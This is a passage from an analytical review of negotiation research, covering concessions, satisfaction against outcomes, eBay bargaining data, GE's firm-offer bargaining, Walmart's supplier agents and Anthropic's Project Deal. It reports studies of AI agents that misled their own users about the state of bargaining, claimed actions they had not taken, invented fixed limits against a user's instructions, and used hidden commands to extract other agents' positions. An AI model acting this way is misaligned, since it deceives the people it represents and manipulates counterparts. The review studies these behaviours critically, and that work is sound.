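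Mell and colleagues write that the strategy did not seem to make Equalist less liked. Across all the agents, however, those that finished further ahead of their opponents were liked less. People also liked agents more when the two sides found trades that raised their combined score. In those negotiations, agents with a large lead were liked less, perhaps because people could see the agent taking most of the extra value. In negotiations without such trades, agents with a large lead were not liked less, but the paper is inconsistent about whether they were liked more. One passage reports that winning agents were, and another reports no relationship.

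These are correlations among agents that differed in many ways. The likeability score also combines satisfaction with the deal and feelings about the opponent, so an agent could score well if people liked it but disliked the terms. The competition does show that an agent can win by a wide margin over three rounds without people coming to dislike it.

### Warmth, dominance and who gets more

Vaccaro and colleagues ran a much larger competition with language models, inviting 253 people from more than 50 countries to write instructions for a negotiating agent. All the agents used GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, so that only the instructions differed. The agents held about 120,000 negotiations with one another over a lease, a job offer and the price of a chair.

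Vaccaro and colleagues had another model score each set of instructions from 0 to 100 for warmth, meaning friendliness and empathy, and for dominance, meaning assertiveness and a focus on one's own interests. Agents with warmer instructions left their counterparts more satisfied and reached more deals. In the lease and job negotiations, where both sides could gain by trading concessions on different issues, warmer agents also earned more points overall. In completed deals alone, however, warmer agents earned fewer points, while more dominant agents earned more points but created less value for the two sides together.

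Warm agents may be well liked but concede too much, though comparing only completed deals can exaggerate this. If a warm agent can keep a difficult counterpart negotiating, it will close some deals that a colder agent would have lost, and those deals probably have worse terms. Its average per deal could then fall even if it never conceded more to the same counterpart.

The agent that claimed the most value used hidden commands to trick other agents into revealing their bargaining positions, then pressed them to go further. Its counterparts rated it in the bottom 4% for subjective value, or satisfaction. The agent with the best combined results for value and satisfaction planned each negotiation carefully, working out its own priorities, its walk-away price and what the other side might want. It reached a deal 81% of the time and ranked in the 99th percentile for value created, the 93rd for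 value claimed and the 97th for its counterparts' subjective value.

This second agent could take a large share without leaving its counterparts worse off if the total was also larger. If an agent takes 60% of 150 points, its counterpart keeps 60, which is more than half of 100. The counterparts may have been delighted because they did well, but the percentiles don't show how many points they earned. In the chair negotiation, however, only the price was at stake, so within a completed deal anything one agent gained came from the other.

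The competition's rules rewarded agents both for claiming value and for pleasing the counterpart. A company might reasonably give its own agent the same two goals, hoping to make money without upsetting its suppliers. The risk is that an agent can meet both goals either by creating value or by using tactics that make people happier with a worse deal. The two scores don't show which approach an agent used, so adding the counterpart's actual gain as a third score would help.

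The satisfaction ratings also came from other AI agents, whose ratings only roughly predict people's. When Vaccaro and colleagues reported their results, 259 people had completed 1,550 negotiations with the agents. The researchers estimate that a reliable ranking requires at least 100 negotiations per agent, or some 20,000 for the roughly 200 agents. There are therefore too few human results yet to tell whether people would have rated the winning agent as highly as the other AI agents did.

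### How newer language models make concessions

In *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around*, Pan, Lyu and colleagues (2026) tested eight more recent models from Anthropic, DeepSeek, OpenAI and Alibaba's Qwen family in seven bargaining games, including the sale of a used car. In one condition, each agent received its principal's preferences in writing and then negotiated alone. In the other, one of the agents could consult a user, played by another language model, who had to approve the final deal. The preferences were the same in both conditions.

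Agents with a user made opening offers that were, on average, 0.30 standard deviations more aggressive. They also conceded in smaller steps in six of the seven games, mainly because they spread their concessions over more offers.

| | No user | With a user |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of offers by the agent | 2.9 | 5.0 |
| Agent presented a flexible preference as fixed | 2.9% | 17.4% |
| Agent misled or pressured the other side, or went beyond the agreed terms | 2.6% | 5.5% |

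A user's involvement moved the agents towards the concession ritual. Agents with a user also earned 13.7% more on average, and 35.8% more in a simple sale where only the price was at stake. Most of the extra money in that sale presumably came from the other side. Having a user made no significant difference in the two games about dividing several kinds of items, where success depends more on finding good trades.

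The high opening offers seem to have mattered more than the small concessions. Among agents using the same model, the typical correlation with earnings was .39 for the opening offer and .18 for the size of concessions. The extra earnings also depended on the user's input, and disappeared when the simulated user answered every question with a message like "I'll leave it to you". A proper conversation at the start, with no useful input afterwards, restored about half of them.

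Some of the agents' tactics resemble the apparent limits that Tey and colleagues studied. One user called a figure a strong target and told the agent not to invent a stricter limit, but the agent told the other side that the figure was non-negotiable. The correlation between such claims and earnings was only .08. Since the other side was always the same model, this is weak evidence of how a person would respond. A buyer who believes the seller can go no lower might be more satisfied, as in the coin experiment, or might give up and leave.

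The agents sometimes misled their own users too. In 14.3% of negotiations with a user, they misreported the state of the bargaining, claimed to have done something they hadn't, or invented a reason to hurry. One agent urged its user to accept a price, claiming the seller would not go lower, although the seller had never said so. A user who relies on the agent's account may therefore be satisfied with a poor deal, for the same reasons that a counterpart might be.

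These results come entirely from simulations, which can differ from experiments with people. *Imperfectly Cooperative Human-AI Interactions* (Cohen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) compared 2,000 simulated conversations with an experiment on 290 people, using the same scenarios. In the simulations, the personalities assigned to the users strongly influenced the results. Among the real participants, the design of the AI agent mattered much more, especially whether it revealed some of its reasoning. If simulated users respond to different things than people do, they may also be a poor guide to how people feel about a concession.

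### Payoffs and feelings in the same experiment

Keskin and colleagues had 66 university students in Turkey plan a holiday with a small humanoid robot programmed with different preferences for the trip. Software used a camera trained on each student's face to estimate how pleasant and how intense the student's feelings were. The robot was more likely to hold its position when these estimates rose and more likely to concede when they fell.

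Every student negotiated with the robot twice. One session used a standard model for reading faces, and the other used one that kept adapting to that student. Concessions made up 37.4% of the students' moves with the adaptive model, compared with 28.1% with the standard one. The robot conceded equally often in both conditions (38.9% of its moves), so the students' increase wasn't a response to more frequent concessions from the robot.

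The robot's own result improved slightly, from 0.73 to 0.75 on a scale from 0 to 1. The students' result went from 0.76 to 0.75, which was not a significant change, but the extra concessions may still have lowered it. The 95% confidence interval for the change runs from a loss of 0.031 to a gain of 0.015, so the students could have lost more than the 0.022 that the robot gained. The analysis found no clear link between the students' concessions and the robot's gain.

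The effect on concessions is less certain because it varied with the order of the sessions. Students who met the adaptive robot first conceded in 38.8% of their moves with it and then in 22.1% with the standard robot. Students who met the standard robot first conceded in 34.5% of their moves with it and then in 36.0% with the adaptive robot. Most of the difference comes from the first group's second session, and a comparison of first sessions alone is inconclusive.

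The students rated the adaptive robot more convincing (3.65 against 3.32 out of 5) and better at taking their emotions into account (3.44 against 3.09). The questionnaire did not ask how satisfied they were with the deal. Even so, the robot's rule gives reason to doubt that contentment protects people in a negotiation, because the robot holds firm when the other person looks pleased.

In *From Overload to Convergence*, Parmar and Silpasuwanchai (2026) recorded payoffs, concessions and satisfaction as 32 people negotiated a lease with an AI landlord over one, three, five or seven issues. Without help, people's payoffs held steady up to three issues and then fell sharply. The researchers attribute this to mental overload, since the AI could keep track of far more combinations than a person could.

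They also tested a display that estimated which agreements the landlord was likely to accept and showed how the range narrowed as the bargaining went on. It improved people's payoffs and made them more satisfied with their own strategy, without shifting value from one side to the other. This suggests that the gap between satisfaction and results is not inevitable and may shrink when people can see more of what the other side would accept. However, people were asked about their strategy, and they could be satisfied with that but still unhappy with the rent.

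Cohen and colleagues also measured both results and experience. Some participants negotiated a salary and a start date with an AI hiring manager, and the researchers recorded their points and their answers to a questionnaire. In one version, the manager lost a point for every point the candidate gained. Revealing the agent's reasoning had the strongest influence on how positive people's experience was. An employer might therefore make candidates happier by having its agent explain itself, whether or not it offered them more money. The explanation could be a harmless courtesy, or it could distract candidates from a low salary.

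None of these experiments randomly varied an agent's pattern of concessions while keeping the final terms the same. Mell, Lucas and Gratch varied the pattern, as did Vahidov, Kersten and Yu, but the terms changed with it. Gratch, Nazari and Johnson kept the offer the same and varied what the opponent said about its preferences. To isolate the effect of an agent's concessions, researchers could have one agent ask for 8,500 from the start and another come down to 8,500 in steps, with neither allowed to go below 8,500 or accept an earlier offer.

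## Evidence from actual markets and contracts

Researchers don't script the offers in an ordinary sale, so field data can't isolate the effect of a concession as cleanly as an experiment can. But the data come from people with real goods and money at stake, and they show whether the laboratory patterns also appear in actual markets.

### Matching concessions on eBay

Sellers on eBay can list an item at a fixed price and also invite offers. If a buyer offers less than the listed price, the two sides can take turns making offers. Backus, Blake and colleagues (2018), in *Sequential Bargaining in the Field*, analysed 88 million of these listings from 2012 and 2013, when each side could make up to three offers. About 25 million listings drew an offer. The first offer averaged 61% of the listed price, 45% of the exchanges ended in a deal, and the average bargained price was 73% of the listed price.

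Most exchanges were short. Sellers accepted 33% of first offers, declined 40% and countered 27%. Only about a fifth of buyers made a second offer, so few pairs traded a series of concessions. Backus and colleagues also found that people haggled less over cheap items, probably because bargaining takes effort whatever the price.

When the bargaining did continue, the average moves on the two sides were often close.

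| How the exchange ended | Seller's average reduction per offer | Buyer's average increase per offer |
|---|---|---|
| Seller accepted the buyer's second offer | $13.37 | $11.58 |
| Seller declined the buyer's second offer | $5.64 | $14.31 |
| Buyer accepted the seller's second counteroffer | $13.39 | $13.07 |
| Buyer declined the seller's second counteroffer | $15.07 | $14.78 |
| Seller accepted the buyer's third offer | $6.63 | $10.94 |
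| Seller declined the buyer's third offer | $2.22 | $12.53 |
| Buyer accepted the seller's third counteroffer | $10.87 | $12.83 |
| Buyer declined the seller's third counteroffer | $11.43 | $13.38 |

When the buyer made the final decision, the two averages were within $2 of each other, whether or not the buyer accepted. When the seller made the final decision and rejected the offer, the buyer had conceded much more than the seller, and over five times as much in the longer exchanges.

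Comparing each move with the one before it gives better evidence of matching than comparing averages, which can be equal even if generous sellers met stingy buyers and stingy sellers met generous ones. Backus and colleagues measure a concession as the fraction of the remaining gap that it closes. If the car seller asks 11,000, the buyer offers 7,000 and the seller comes down to 10,000, the seller has closed a quarter of the gap. Backus and Tadelis (2020) report in *Empirical Analysis of Bargaining* that larger concessions on one side drew larger concessions from the other. The abstract of *Sequential Bargaining in the Field* (2020) lists this pattern among the robust findings that existing economic models cannot explain.

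The rule of reciprocal concessions predicts this pattern, but Pruitt and Drews did not find it in the laboratory, where people responded the same way to large and small concessions. Because these concessions were not assigned at random, the pattern may have another explanation. A buyer's large concession may show the seller that a deal is within reach, which gives even a seller who feels no duty to reciprocate a reason to lower the price.

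The pattern also fails when the first offer is close to the asking price. Send and Serena (2022), in *An Empirical Analysis of Insistent Bargaining*, used the same records to study sellers who answered a first offer by repeating their asking price. Sellers were most likely to do this when the offer was very low, as the pattern predicts, or very close to the asking price. Sellers who refuse to move for a generous offer may be hoping to get the full price from an eager buyer.

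Only 1.31% of sellers' first counteroffers repeated the asking price. This figure understates how many sellers held firm, because sellers can also hold firm by declining, and Send and Serena excluded exchanges in which the seller declined and the buyer made another offer.

Sellers who repeated their price were less likely to reach a deal, and when they did reach one, the price was not significantly different. These sellers also tended to start with a lower asking price relative to what the same item usually sold for. Many of them therefore resembled the seller in deal A, and buyers seem to have given them little credit for a reasonable opening price, as in Komorita and Brenner's experiment with a firm fair offer. The price result is weaker than the size of the dataset suggests, because only about 157,000 of the 6.7 million exchanges had both a final price and a usual price to compare it with,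 and probably no more than about 2,000 of those involved a seller who repeated the asking price.

### Splitting the difference

About 7% of the offers buyers and sellers made on eBay were exactly halfway between the last two offers. Backus and colleagues estimate that proposing the midpoint raised the chance of acceptance by 5 to 10 percentage points, so people were more likely to accept an even split than an offer slightly better for them. *Fairness in Incomplete Information Bargaining* (Keniston, Larsen and colleagues, 2021) reports the same preference in seven settings, including used cars, rickshaw rides, housing and insurance claims for injuries.

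Splitting the difference between two offers may not split the surplus fairly, even though it seems fair. Suppose again that the car seller would take 6,000 and the buyer would pay 10,000. If the seller opens at 9,000 and the buyer offers 7,000, they meet at 8,000 and each gets half of the surplus. If the seller opens at 11,000 and the buyer still offers 7,000, they meet at 9,000 and the buyer gets a quarter. Backus and Tadelis point out that anyone who expects the other side to split the difference has a reason to open with an extreme offer. In nearly every category on eBay, items open to offers did have higher listed prices on average than items that weren't, although they may also have been different kinds of items.

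Chris Voss, a former FBI negotiator who teaches bargaining, opposes splitting the difference. Fortune (2021) gives one reason, which is that it makes both sides more likely to be dissatisfied. The eBay records can't settle this because they cover what people accepted, not how they felt about it. The closest measure of satisfaction is sellers' feedback, but it averaged 99.4% positive, so it can barely distinguish delighted buyers from resentful ones. Buyers may also be rating the delivery as much as the price.

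Green and Plunkett (2022), in *The Science of the Deal*, used the records to train software agents to bargain as profitably as possible. The buying agent opened lower than human buyers and bargained for longer. The selling agent used offers to judge how much the buyer would pay, which human sellers tended not to do. According to Send and Serena, it was especially harsh with buyers who made generous offers, and it sold more items at higher prices than people did.

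If those results carry over to live bargaining, human sellers who reciprocate generosity are giving up money. A company that trained an agent only to maximise its profit might get one that benefits from other people's reciprocity without reciprocating.

### A company that refused to haggle

General Electric spent years trying to do without the concession ritual. After a 1946 strike ended in a settlement it later called a debacle, the company adopted a method associated with one of its vice presidents, Lemuel Boulware. It asked local managers what employees wanted, researched the costs, and assembled a single complete offer, which it promoted to employees much as it promoted its products to customers. It would change the offer if a union pointed out facts it had missed, but not just because the union disagreed.

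The federal appeals court ruling on the method, *National Labor Relations Board v. General Electric Company* (2d Cir. 1969), describes the company's reasons. General Electric objected to bargaining in which both sides made unreasonable demands and then settled on a middle ground they had foreseen from the start. It also thought haggling let a union take credit for winning what the company had been willing to offer all along. That was probably shrewd, since people in Ward and colleagues' experiment were more willing to accept a proposal when they got the credit for it.

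The dispute that reached the court began in 1960, when the company was bargaining with the International Union of Electrical, Radio and Machine Workers, which represented about 70,000 of its employees. The company presented its offer at the end of August and publicised it the next day, although the union had asked for time to suggest changes first. The company made few changes to the offer after that. The union went on strike on 2 October, gave in on 22 October, and signed without having seen the full contract.

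The union complained to the National Labor Relations Board (NLRB), the federal agency that enforces the duty to bargain in good faith. In its 1964 *General Electric Company* decision, the board found three specific violations and also condemned the company's overall approach. The appeals court upheld nearly all of the decision five years later, with one of the three judges dissenting in part. Some of the conduct at issue had little to do with refusing to haggle.

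| What the company did | Was it necessary for a firm offer? | The court majority's view |
|---|---|---|
| Made its best offer first and declined to haggle | Yes | Not forbidden in itself |
| Withheld cost figures that the union needed to judge the offer | No | Violation |
| Offered strike truces to local branches, bypassing the national negotiators | No | Violation, except for one letter that only passed on information |
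| Proposed an insurance plan and refused to discuss it | No | Violation |
| Told employees so publicly that it would not move that it could no longer do so | No | Bad faith, in combination with take-it-or-leave-it bargaining |

The majority added that it was not requiring employers to make concessions or engage in "auction bargaining". The dissenting judge, Henry Friendly, agreed that withholding the cost figures and going to the local branches were unlawful, but thought the finding of overall bad faith intruded on matters that Congress had left to the parties. An employer could lawfully make one fair offer and stand by it, provided it shared information and stayed able to change its mind, so the case is poor evidence that the law demands a ritual of concessions.

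It is also hard to tell how much of the union's anger came from the absence of the usual exchange of concessions. The union may also have resented the company's evasiveness. When its negotiator was asked how many employees a proposal would have helped, he answered, "Somewhere between zero and 100 per cent."

One episode suggests that concessions mattered for their own sake. Shortly before the strike, the union asked to move some of the money already in the offer into unemployment benefits, at no extra cost to the company. The court described this as a search for a way to save face. The company's chief negotiator replied that changing the offer so late would make the company "look ridiculous". The change may not have been purely symbolic, though, since members might have preferred the benefits to the wages they would have given up.

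Unlike car buyers, union leaders have to show their members that they achieved something, so they have a reason to want visible concessions. An offer that never changes gives them nothing to show. The same could apply to a supplier's sales manager who bargains with an AI agent and then has to explain the result to an employer.

Nobody established whether the employees would have got better terms by haggling. Friendly noted that the fairness of the offer was not in dispute, although union officials had called the wage offer inadequate. The withheld figures also matter because someone who receives a single firm offer can't learn anything from how the other side moves and needs outside information to judge the offer. A company that wants people to accept a fair offer without haggling has to let them check that it is fair.

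### Walmart's suppliers

Walmart's use of Pactum's software is the best-known case of a company letting an agent bargain with people over real contracts. Harvard Business Review's *How Walmart Automated Supplier Negotiations* reports that about 20% of Walmart's more than 100,000 suppliers had signed standard terms, often without negotiation. Paying people to bargain with these smaller suppliers would have cost more than it gained.

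According to a summary of the article by Packative, a packaging firm, Walmart hoped to reach agreement with 20% of the 89 suppliers in a three-month pilot and reached it with 64%. Walmart then extended the system to more than 2,000 suppliers in several countries.

| Measure | Reported result |
|---|---|
| Suppliers who reached agreement | 68% |
| Average saving for Walmart | About 3% |
| Average extra time for Walmart to pay | 35 days |
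| Average length of a negotiation | 11 days |
| Smaller suppliers who preferred the software to a human negotiator | About 75% |

These figures come from the side that gained from the savings. Michael DeWitt, who co-wrote the article, brought the software into Walmart's international business. Pactum reports an even more flattering figure on its customer page, that 90% of suppliers called the negotiation the easiest they had ever had, though an easy negotiation can still end in bad terms.

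The comparison with human negotiators is also less informative than it looks. According to an interview in Procurement Magazine (2026) that is favourable to Pactum, companies do not negotiate with the vast majority of their suppliers because they lack the staff. Many of Walmart's smaller suppliers may therefore have been comparing the software with no negotiation. They could reasonably prefer the software and still get a small share of the surplus.

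A supplier that sells Walmart $100,000 of goods a year and borrows at 8% would lose $3,000 a year from a 3% price cut. Waiting another 35 days for each payment would cost it about $770 a year in interest. The 3% and 35 days are averages that may come from different contracts, so few suppliers may have accepted both. A supplier may also have received something worth more than it gave up, such as larger orders or a longer contract.

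None of the reported figures measures the value of what suppliers received or compares their terms with those a human buyer or another customer would have agreed to. The agreement rate doesn't measure how good the terms were, since suppliers with few alternatives might accept almost anything above their reservation price. Neither do the satisfaction figures, since laboratory experiments have shown that negotiators' satisfaction can differ from their outcomes. And if only suppliers who reached agreement answered the survey, it missed nearly a third of those who negotiated.

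Companies have since extended such systems. According to *How AI Is Reshaping Supplier Negotiations*, from MIT's logistics centre, Walmart's software settles some terms for restocking frequently purchased goods without human approval. At the shipping company Maersk, the software got better prices the more often it had negotiated with a supplier. If only the price was at stake, the supplier lost what Maersk gained. The software may be learning about each supplier's limit faster than the supplier learns about Maersk's.

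### Project Deal

Unlike the Walmart figures, Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) compares people in similar positions who got different terms. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, recruited 69 of its employees in December 2025 and gave each a budget of $100. Claude interviewed them for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to sell and buy, at what prices, and how their agent should behave. The agents then traded with one another on the company's messaging system, and nobody could step in or approve a deal.

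The agents traded in four separate markets at once, with the same people and goods in each. In two markets, every agent ran on Claude Opus 4.5, then Anthropic's strongest model. In the other two, each person's agent had an even chance of running on Opus or the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. One of the all-Opus markets was real. Its agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and people later handed over the goods. Participants didn't learn which market was real, or how the markets differed, until they had finished a survey about all four.

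| Outcome | Effect of having Opus instead of Haiku | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Deals completed per person | 2.07 more | .001 |
| Chance of selling an item | 6.6 percentage points higher | .057 |
| Price received for the same item | $2.68 higher | .030 |
| Price paid for the same item | $2.45 lower | .015 |
| Satisfaction with a deal (1 to 7) | 0.22 higher | .378 |

The price differences are large relative to the median price of $12. One seller's broken folding bike went to the same buyer for $65 when Opus represented the seller and for $38 when Haiku did. Each person took part in about five deals in the real market, so having Haiku would have cost someone around $14 in worse prices, not counting the deals Haiku failed to make. Anthropic cautions that the price effects may be overstated if Opus was also better at finding good opportunities to trade.

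People's opinions of their deals differed much less between models than the prices did. They rated the fairness of each deal from 1 (unfair to one party) to 7 (unfair to the other), and the average was 4.05 for deals made by Opus and 4.06 for deals made by Haiku, both near the midpoint. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 ranked their Opus results higher and 11 ranked their Haiku results higher. Anthropic concludes that people with the weaker model didn't seem to notice their disadvantage.

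This is the closest thing so far to field evidence that people can get worse terms without noticing. It is stronger than it looks because people saw their results from all four markets before ranking them, a comparison car buyers never get. But the bundles contained different goods, so someone who badly wanted a particular item might reasonably prefer the market where they got it, even at a worse price.

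The sample was also too small to show that people were equally satisfied. With 28 people, at least 20 would have had to prefer Opus for the difference to be statistically significant. If 70% of all such users preferred their Opus results, an experiment of this size would detect that preference only about half the time. The satisfaction estimate is similarly imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval (calculated from its p-value) from roughly 0.3 points in Haiku's favour to 0.7 points in Opus's. Both results lean towards Opus, so people may have partly noticed the difference.

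The fairness averages may also hide complaints. If the two ends of the scale stood for the buyer and the seller, people whose Haiku agents sold too cheaply would answer towards one end, and those whose Haiku agents paid too much would answer towards the other. Their answers would cancel out, and the average would stay near 4 even if everyone had noticed the bad price.

The agents' own principals gave the ratings, so the results provide evidence on whether people can tell when their own agent has served them badly, as Pan and colleagues' agents did when they misled users. No one in Project Deal bargained directly against an agent, so the results provide little evidence of how people feel after doing so.

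Anthropic also varied the model, not the pattern of concessions, and Opus and Haiku could have differed in many ways, including how high they opened and how well they picked trading partners. The agents did sometimes trade concessions. In one market, a bike's seller asked $75, the buyer's agent offered $55, and they split the difference at $65. When selling a lab-grown ruby, Opus asked $60 and interested buyers bid the price up to $65, while Haiku asked $40 and came down to $35. The buyer who got a concession from Haiku also got the better price, which is the opposite of what happens in deals A and B.

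Some participants had asked their agents to bargain hard, which allowed a rough test of bargaining style. Aggressive sellers got about $6 more per item, but they had also set asking prices about $26 higher, and the difference was no longer significant once Anthropic accounted for this. Aggressive buyers did not pay less. In the 2025 agent competition, by contrast, agents that shared a model got very different results from different instructions.

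Anthropic's adjustment may remove part of what it was meant to measure, since a high asking price is one of the main ways to bargain hard. The aggressive sellers may also have owned more valuable things. The data can't separate these explanations because participants chose their own instructions. Assigning the instructions at random would separate them.

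## Whether satisfaction makes up for worse terms

Suppose the buyer in deal B, who paid 8,500 after the seller came down from 11,000, is happier than the buyer in deal A, who paid 7,500 to a seller who never moved. A company whose agent bargains like the seller in deal B could defend it like this:

1. The buyer agreed to the price.
2. The buyer is better off than with no deal.
3. The buyer is pleased.
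4. Someone who agreed, gained and is pleased has nothing to complain about.

The first three statements may all be true. A critic therefore has to show that they don't support the fourth.

### Better off than what?

Every price between 6,000 and 10,000, even 9,900, is better than no deal, so that standard doesn't help to decide which of them is acceptable.

The comparison also ignores the other deals that were possible. This seller would have taken 7,500, and the buyer in deal B is 1,000 worse off than in deal A. The company can reply that nobody owed the buyer deal A. A seller who asks 8,500 and gets it has taken nothing that belonged to the buyer, just as a buyer who talks the price down to 6,100 hasn't robbed the seller. This is a good reply, and it means that getting a small share of the surplus doesn't in itself wrong the buyer. A complaint about a single sale therefore has to concern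 how the seller got the price.

The reply is weaker when one company's agent bargains with thousands of people. Good and bad deals may roughly even out over time among people who haggle with one another, but if the same skilled agent is always on the other side, the people it bargains with bear all the losses. If 10,000 buyers each pay an extra 1,000, the company gains 10 million at their expense, even though each buyer gained something from the deal and few will object.

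### What the pleasure is worth

Whether the happier buyer is also better off depends on what we count as being better off. If only good and bad feelings matter, the pleasure of deal B is a benefit, whatever caused it. Under the earlier formula, a buyer who cares a lot about bargains (λ = 0.6) has a satisfaction of 3,000 in deal B and 2,500 in deal A, so on this view that buyer seems better off with deal B by the equivalent of 500.

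But the formula describes only how the buyer feels about the sale. The missing 1,000 could have paid for a holiday or for heating, and the buyer in deal B doesn't know it is missing. Someone who thinks only feelings matter has to count the pleasure these would have brought too. So even on this view, which is the most favourable to the company, a rating given at the end of a negotiation leaves out much of what matters.

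Curhan and colleagues treat good feelings about a negotiation as worth having for their own sake, and point out that people often give up money for them. People accept less from friends and relatives to protect the relationship. In ultimatum games, where one person proposes how to split some money and the other can only accept or leave both with nothing, people often give up money to feel they treated a stranger fairly. People in these cases usually have some idea of what they are giving up, whereas the buyer in deal B never decided to spend 1,000 on a pleasant negotiation.

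Judging the deals by money alone is simple but too strict. By that standard, deal A is better by 1,000 however the buyer feels, and the buyers in deals B and C did equally well because both paid 8,500. But if the buyer in deal B enjoys the deal more because the seller came down, it seems perverse to say that they did equally well.

A third approach is to consider what the buyer would choose if they knew the facts. If the seller said, "You can have the car for 7,500 now, or I can start at 11,000 and let you talk me down to 8,500," nearly everyone would presumably take the 7,500. A few people who love haggling might pay the extra 1,000 for an afternoon's entertainment. Given a choice between deals B and C, many more might choose to haggle. This test seems the most useful of the three because it includes the pleasure but lets the buyer decide what it is worth.

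One objection is that the offer would spoil the pleasure, since few people feel proud of winning a concession they know is staged. Similarly, the coin buyers in Novemsky and Schweitzer's experiment were much less satisfied after learning how low the seller would have gone. The company could conclude that it is kinder not to tell people, but if buyers would stop being pleased once they learned the facts, their pleasure is poor evidence that they would have accepted the trade.

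A better argument for deal B is that the seller has the extra 1,000, so the two sides together have as much money as in deal A, and the buyer is happier. Someone who cares only about the combined benefit could reasonably prefer deal B. But the buyer may still have a complaint even if the seller's gain offsets the buyer's loss. A seller who opened at 10,000 and came down to 7,500 might also give the buyer much of the same pleasure without taking the extra 1,000.

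### What good feelings lead to later

Satisfaction might also benefit the buyer over time. *The Effects of Subjective Value on Future Consequences* argues that negotiators should care how both sides feel because those feelings have objective consequences. For the buyer in deal B, it matters who benefits from those consequences.

Curhan, Elfenbein and Kilduff (2009), in *Getting Off on the Right Foot*, surveyed employees who had negotiated job offers, then surveyed them again a year later. Those who felt better about the negotiation were more satisfied with their pay and jobs, and less inclined to leave. The economic terms they won had no apparent effect on any of these. Good feelings from a negotiation may therefore last a long time, which supports the company's case if feelings are what matter.

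The employer also benefits, perhaps more than the employee. An employee who is content with a poor salary is less likely to look for a better one, so satisfaction could keep them underpaid for longer. The survey also can't show that the negotiation caused the later contentment. Cheerful people may rate everything highly, and an employer that treats candidates well probably treats its staff well too.

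The result that most favours the buyer comes from *The objective value of subjective value* (Curhan, Elfenbein and Eisenkraft, 2010), in which people negotiated in two rounds. Those who felt better after the first round earned more in the second, and so did the two sides together, even after the researchers controlled for each person's first-round earnings.

But because of that control, the result applies to people who felt differently about similar terms, like the buyers in deals B and C. It doesn't show that good feelings make up for worse terms. To catch up with the buyer in deal A, the buyer in deal B would need to earn an extra 1,000 in later deals because of how the first one felt. That seems unlikely if the later deals are also about a single price, since the two sides would have no joint gains to find.

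How people felt about the first round also predicted whether they wanted to negotiate with the same counterpart again, while their economic results did not. This is good for someone whose counterpart treats them well, but it leads the buyer in deal B back to the seller who charged more.

Good feelings usually help in later negotiations, but not always. *The Dark Side of Subjective Value in Sequential Negotiations* (Becker and Curhan, 2018) examines an exception and connects it to pride and anger. People also respond to terms when they are aware of them. In *Accounting for reciprocity in negotiation and social exchange* (Mislin, Boumgarden and colleagues, 2015), a profitable or unprofitable exchange changed how people felt about their counterpart and the positions they opened with in the next negotiation. So a company that relies on its counterparts' goodwill also relies on them not finding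 out what they lost.

### Work done after haggling

A seller has little left to do after handing over a car, but a painter or supplier still has to do the work after agreeing to a deal, and can do it well or badly. *Getting to less* (Hart and Schweitzer, 2020) reports six experiments that tested whether bargaining over a wage affects the work that follows.

In the first experiment, 211 people each agreed on a wage by online chat with an "employer", an assistant following a script. The employer had 500 points to spend. It offered half of the participants 150 and raised the offer in steps to 250, and told the other half that the wage was 250 and not negotiable. Everyone then had up to seven minutes to count how often the letter "e" appeared in strings of letters. Each correct answer earned the employer 5 points and the worker nothing, so effort was voluntary.

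The later experiments changed the task, the setting or who made the first offer.

| Experiment | Participants | Task | Work done after haggling | Work done for a fixed wage | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 211 | Counting letters | 24.7 strings | 34.2 strings | −28% |
| 2 | 162 | Writing short essays | 96.4 words | 132.6 words | −27% |
| 3 | 259 | Moving sliders, with the worker opening | 37.9 sliders | 44.0 sliders | −14% |
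| 4 | 190 | Counting letters, half after meeting in person | 21.5 strings | 26.4 strings | −19% |
| 5 | 188 | Counting letters, after a three-issue contract | 23.9 strings | 29.6 strings | −19% |
| 6 | 232 | Moving items on a screen | 31.0 items | 40.7 items | −24% |

People who haggled did less work in all six experiments. In the third and sixth, the difference was statistically significant only after adjusting for other factors, such as the wage people had expected. But the consistency of this result across different tasks and participants is fairly convincing.

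The loss falls on the employer. In the first experiment, a few workers settled for less than 250, which saved the employer about 8 points per worker on average, but the drop in correct answers cost it 47.5. The workers received a similar wage for less effort, so the experiments don't show that haggling harmed them. The results give a company that depends on the other side's goodwill after the deal a selfish reason to avoid haggling.

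They also come close to comparing deals B and C, since one employer retreated to 250 and the other started there. In the fifth experiment, Hart and Schweitzer used parts of the Subjective Value Inventory to ask people how they felt. Those who had haggled felt better about the process (3.31 against 2.87 out of 7) and felt they had more power over the contract (3.00 against 1.70). They felt no better about the outcome (3.28 against 3.30) and saw more conflict with the employer (4.33 against 3.79).

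So a retreat can make people happier with how a negotiation went while making them see the other side as more of an opponent. A company that asked only about the process would conclude that haggling had gone well and miss the 19% drop in work. Answers to the process questions were not very consistent with one another, though, and people answered everything after the task, so some who had done little work may have described the employer as an opponent to excuse themselves.

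### Satisfaction that rests on a false belief

The buyer in deal B may be pleased because they think the seller gave something up. If the seller always meant to sell for 8,500, that belief is false. How much the false belief matters depends partly on how the seller created it.

Rogers, Zeckhauser and colleagues (2017), in *Artful Paltering*, separate three kinds of deception. In a lie of omission, someone lets another person keep a mistaken belief. In a lie of commission, they say something false. Paltering is the use of true statements to create a false impression. A car seller whose real limit is 6,000 could mislead the buyer in similar ways:

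- **A silent retreat.** The seller comes down from 11,000 to 8,500 without comment and leaves the buyer to draw conclusions.
- **A misleading truth.** The seller says, "I've never sold one of these for less than 8,500," which is true because they have never sold one before.
- **A lie about the limit.** The seller says, "8,500 is the lowest I can go."

The silent retreat is the easiest to defend. An asking price is not a claim about the seller's limit, and most people who haggle expect it to fall. A buyer who understands this and still enjoys bringing the price down isn't mistaken, so there is no reason to discount their pleasure. The defence is weaker if the seller has planned the steps to suggest a false limit, as with the shrinking concessions that Tey and colleagues studied, because that seller encourages the buyer's mistake, even without saying anything false.

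People seem to find paltering easier to excuse than lying. When Rogers and colleagues surveyed 184 executives on a negotiation course, 52% said they paltered in at least some of their negotiations, while 21% said they lied outright in at least some. About a third thought they were being honest when they paltered, compared with 5% when they lied. In another experiment, people imagined selling a car with a history of breakdowns and could earn a real bonus. When the dishonest option was a misleading truth, 71% took it, compared with 55% when it was a lie, even though the lie was more likely to earn the bonus (80% against 60%).

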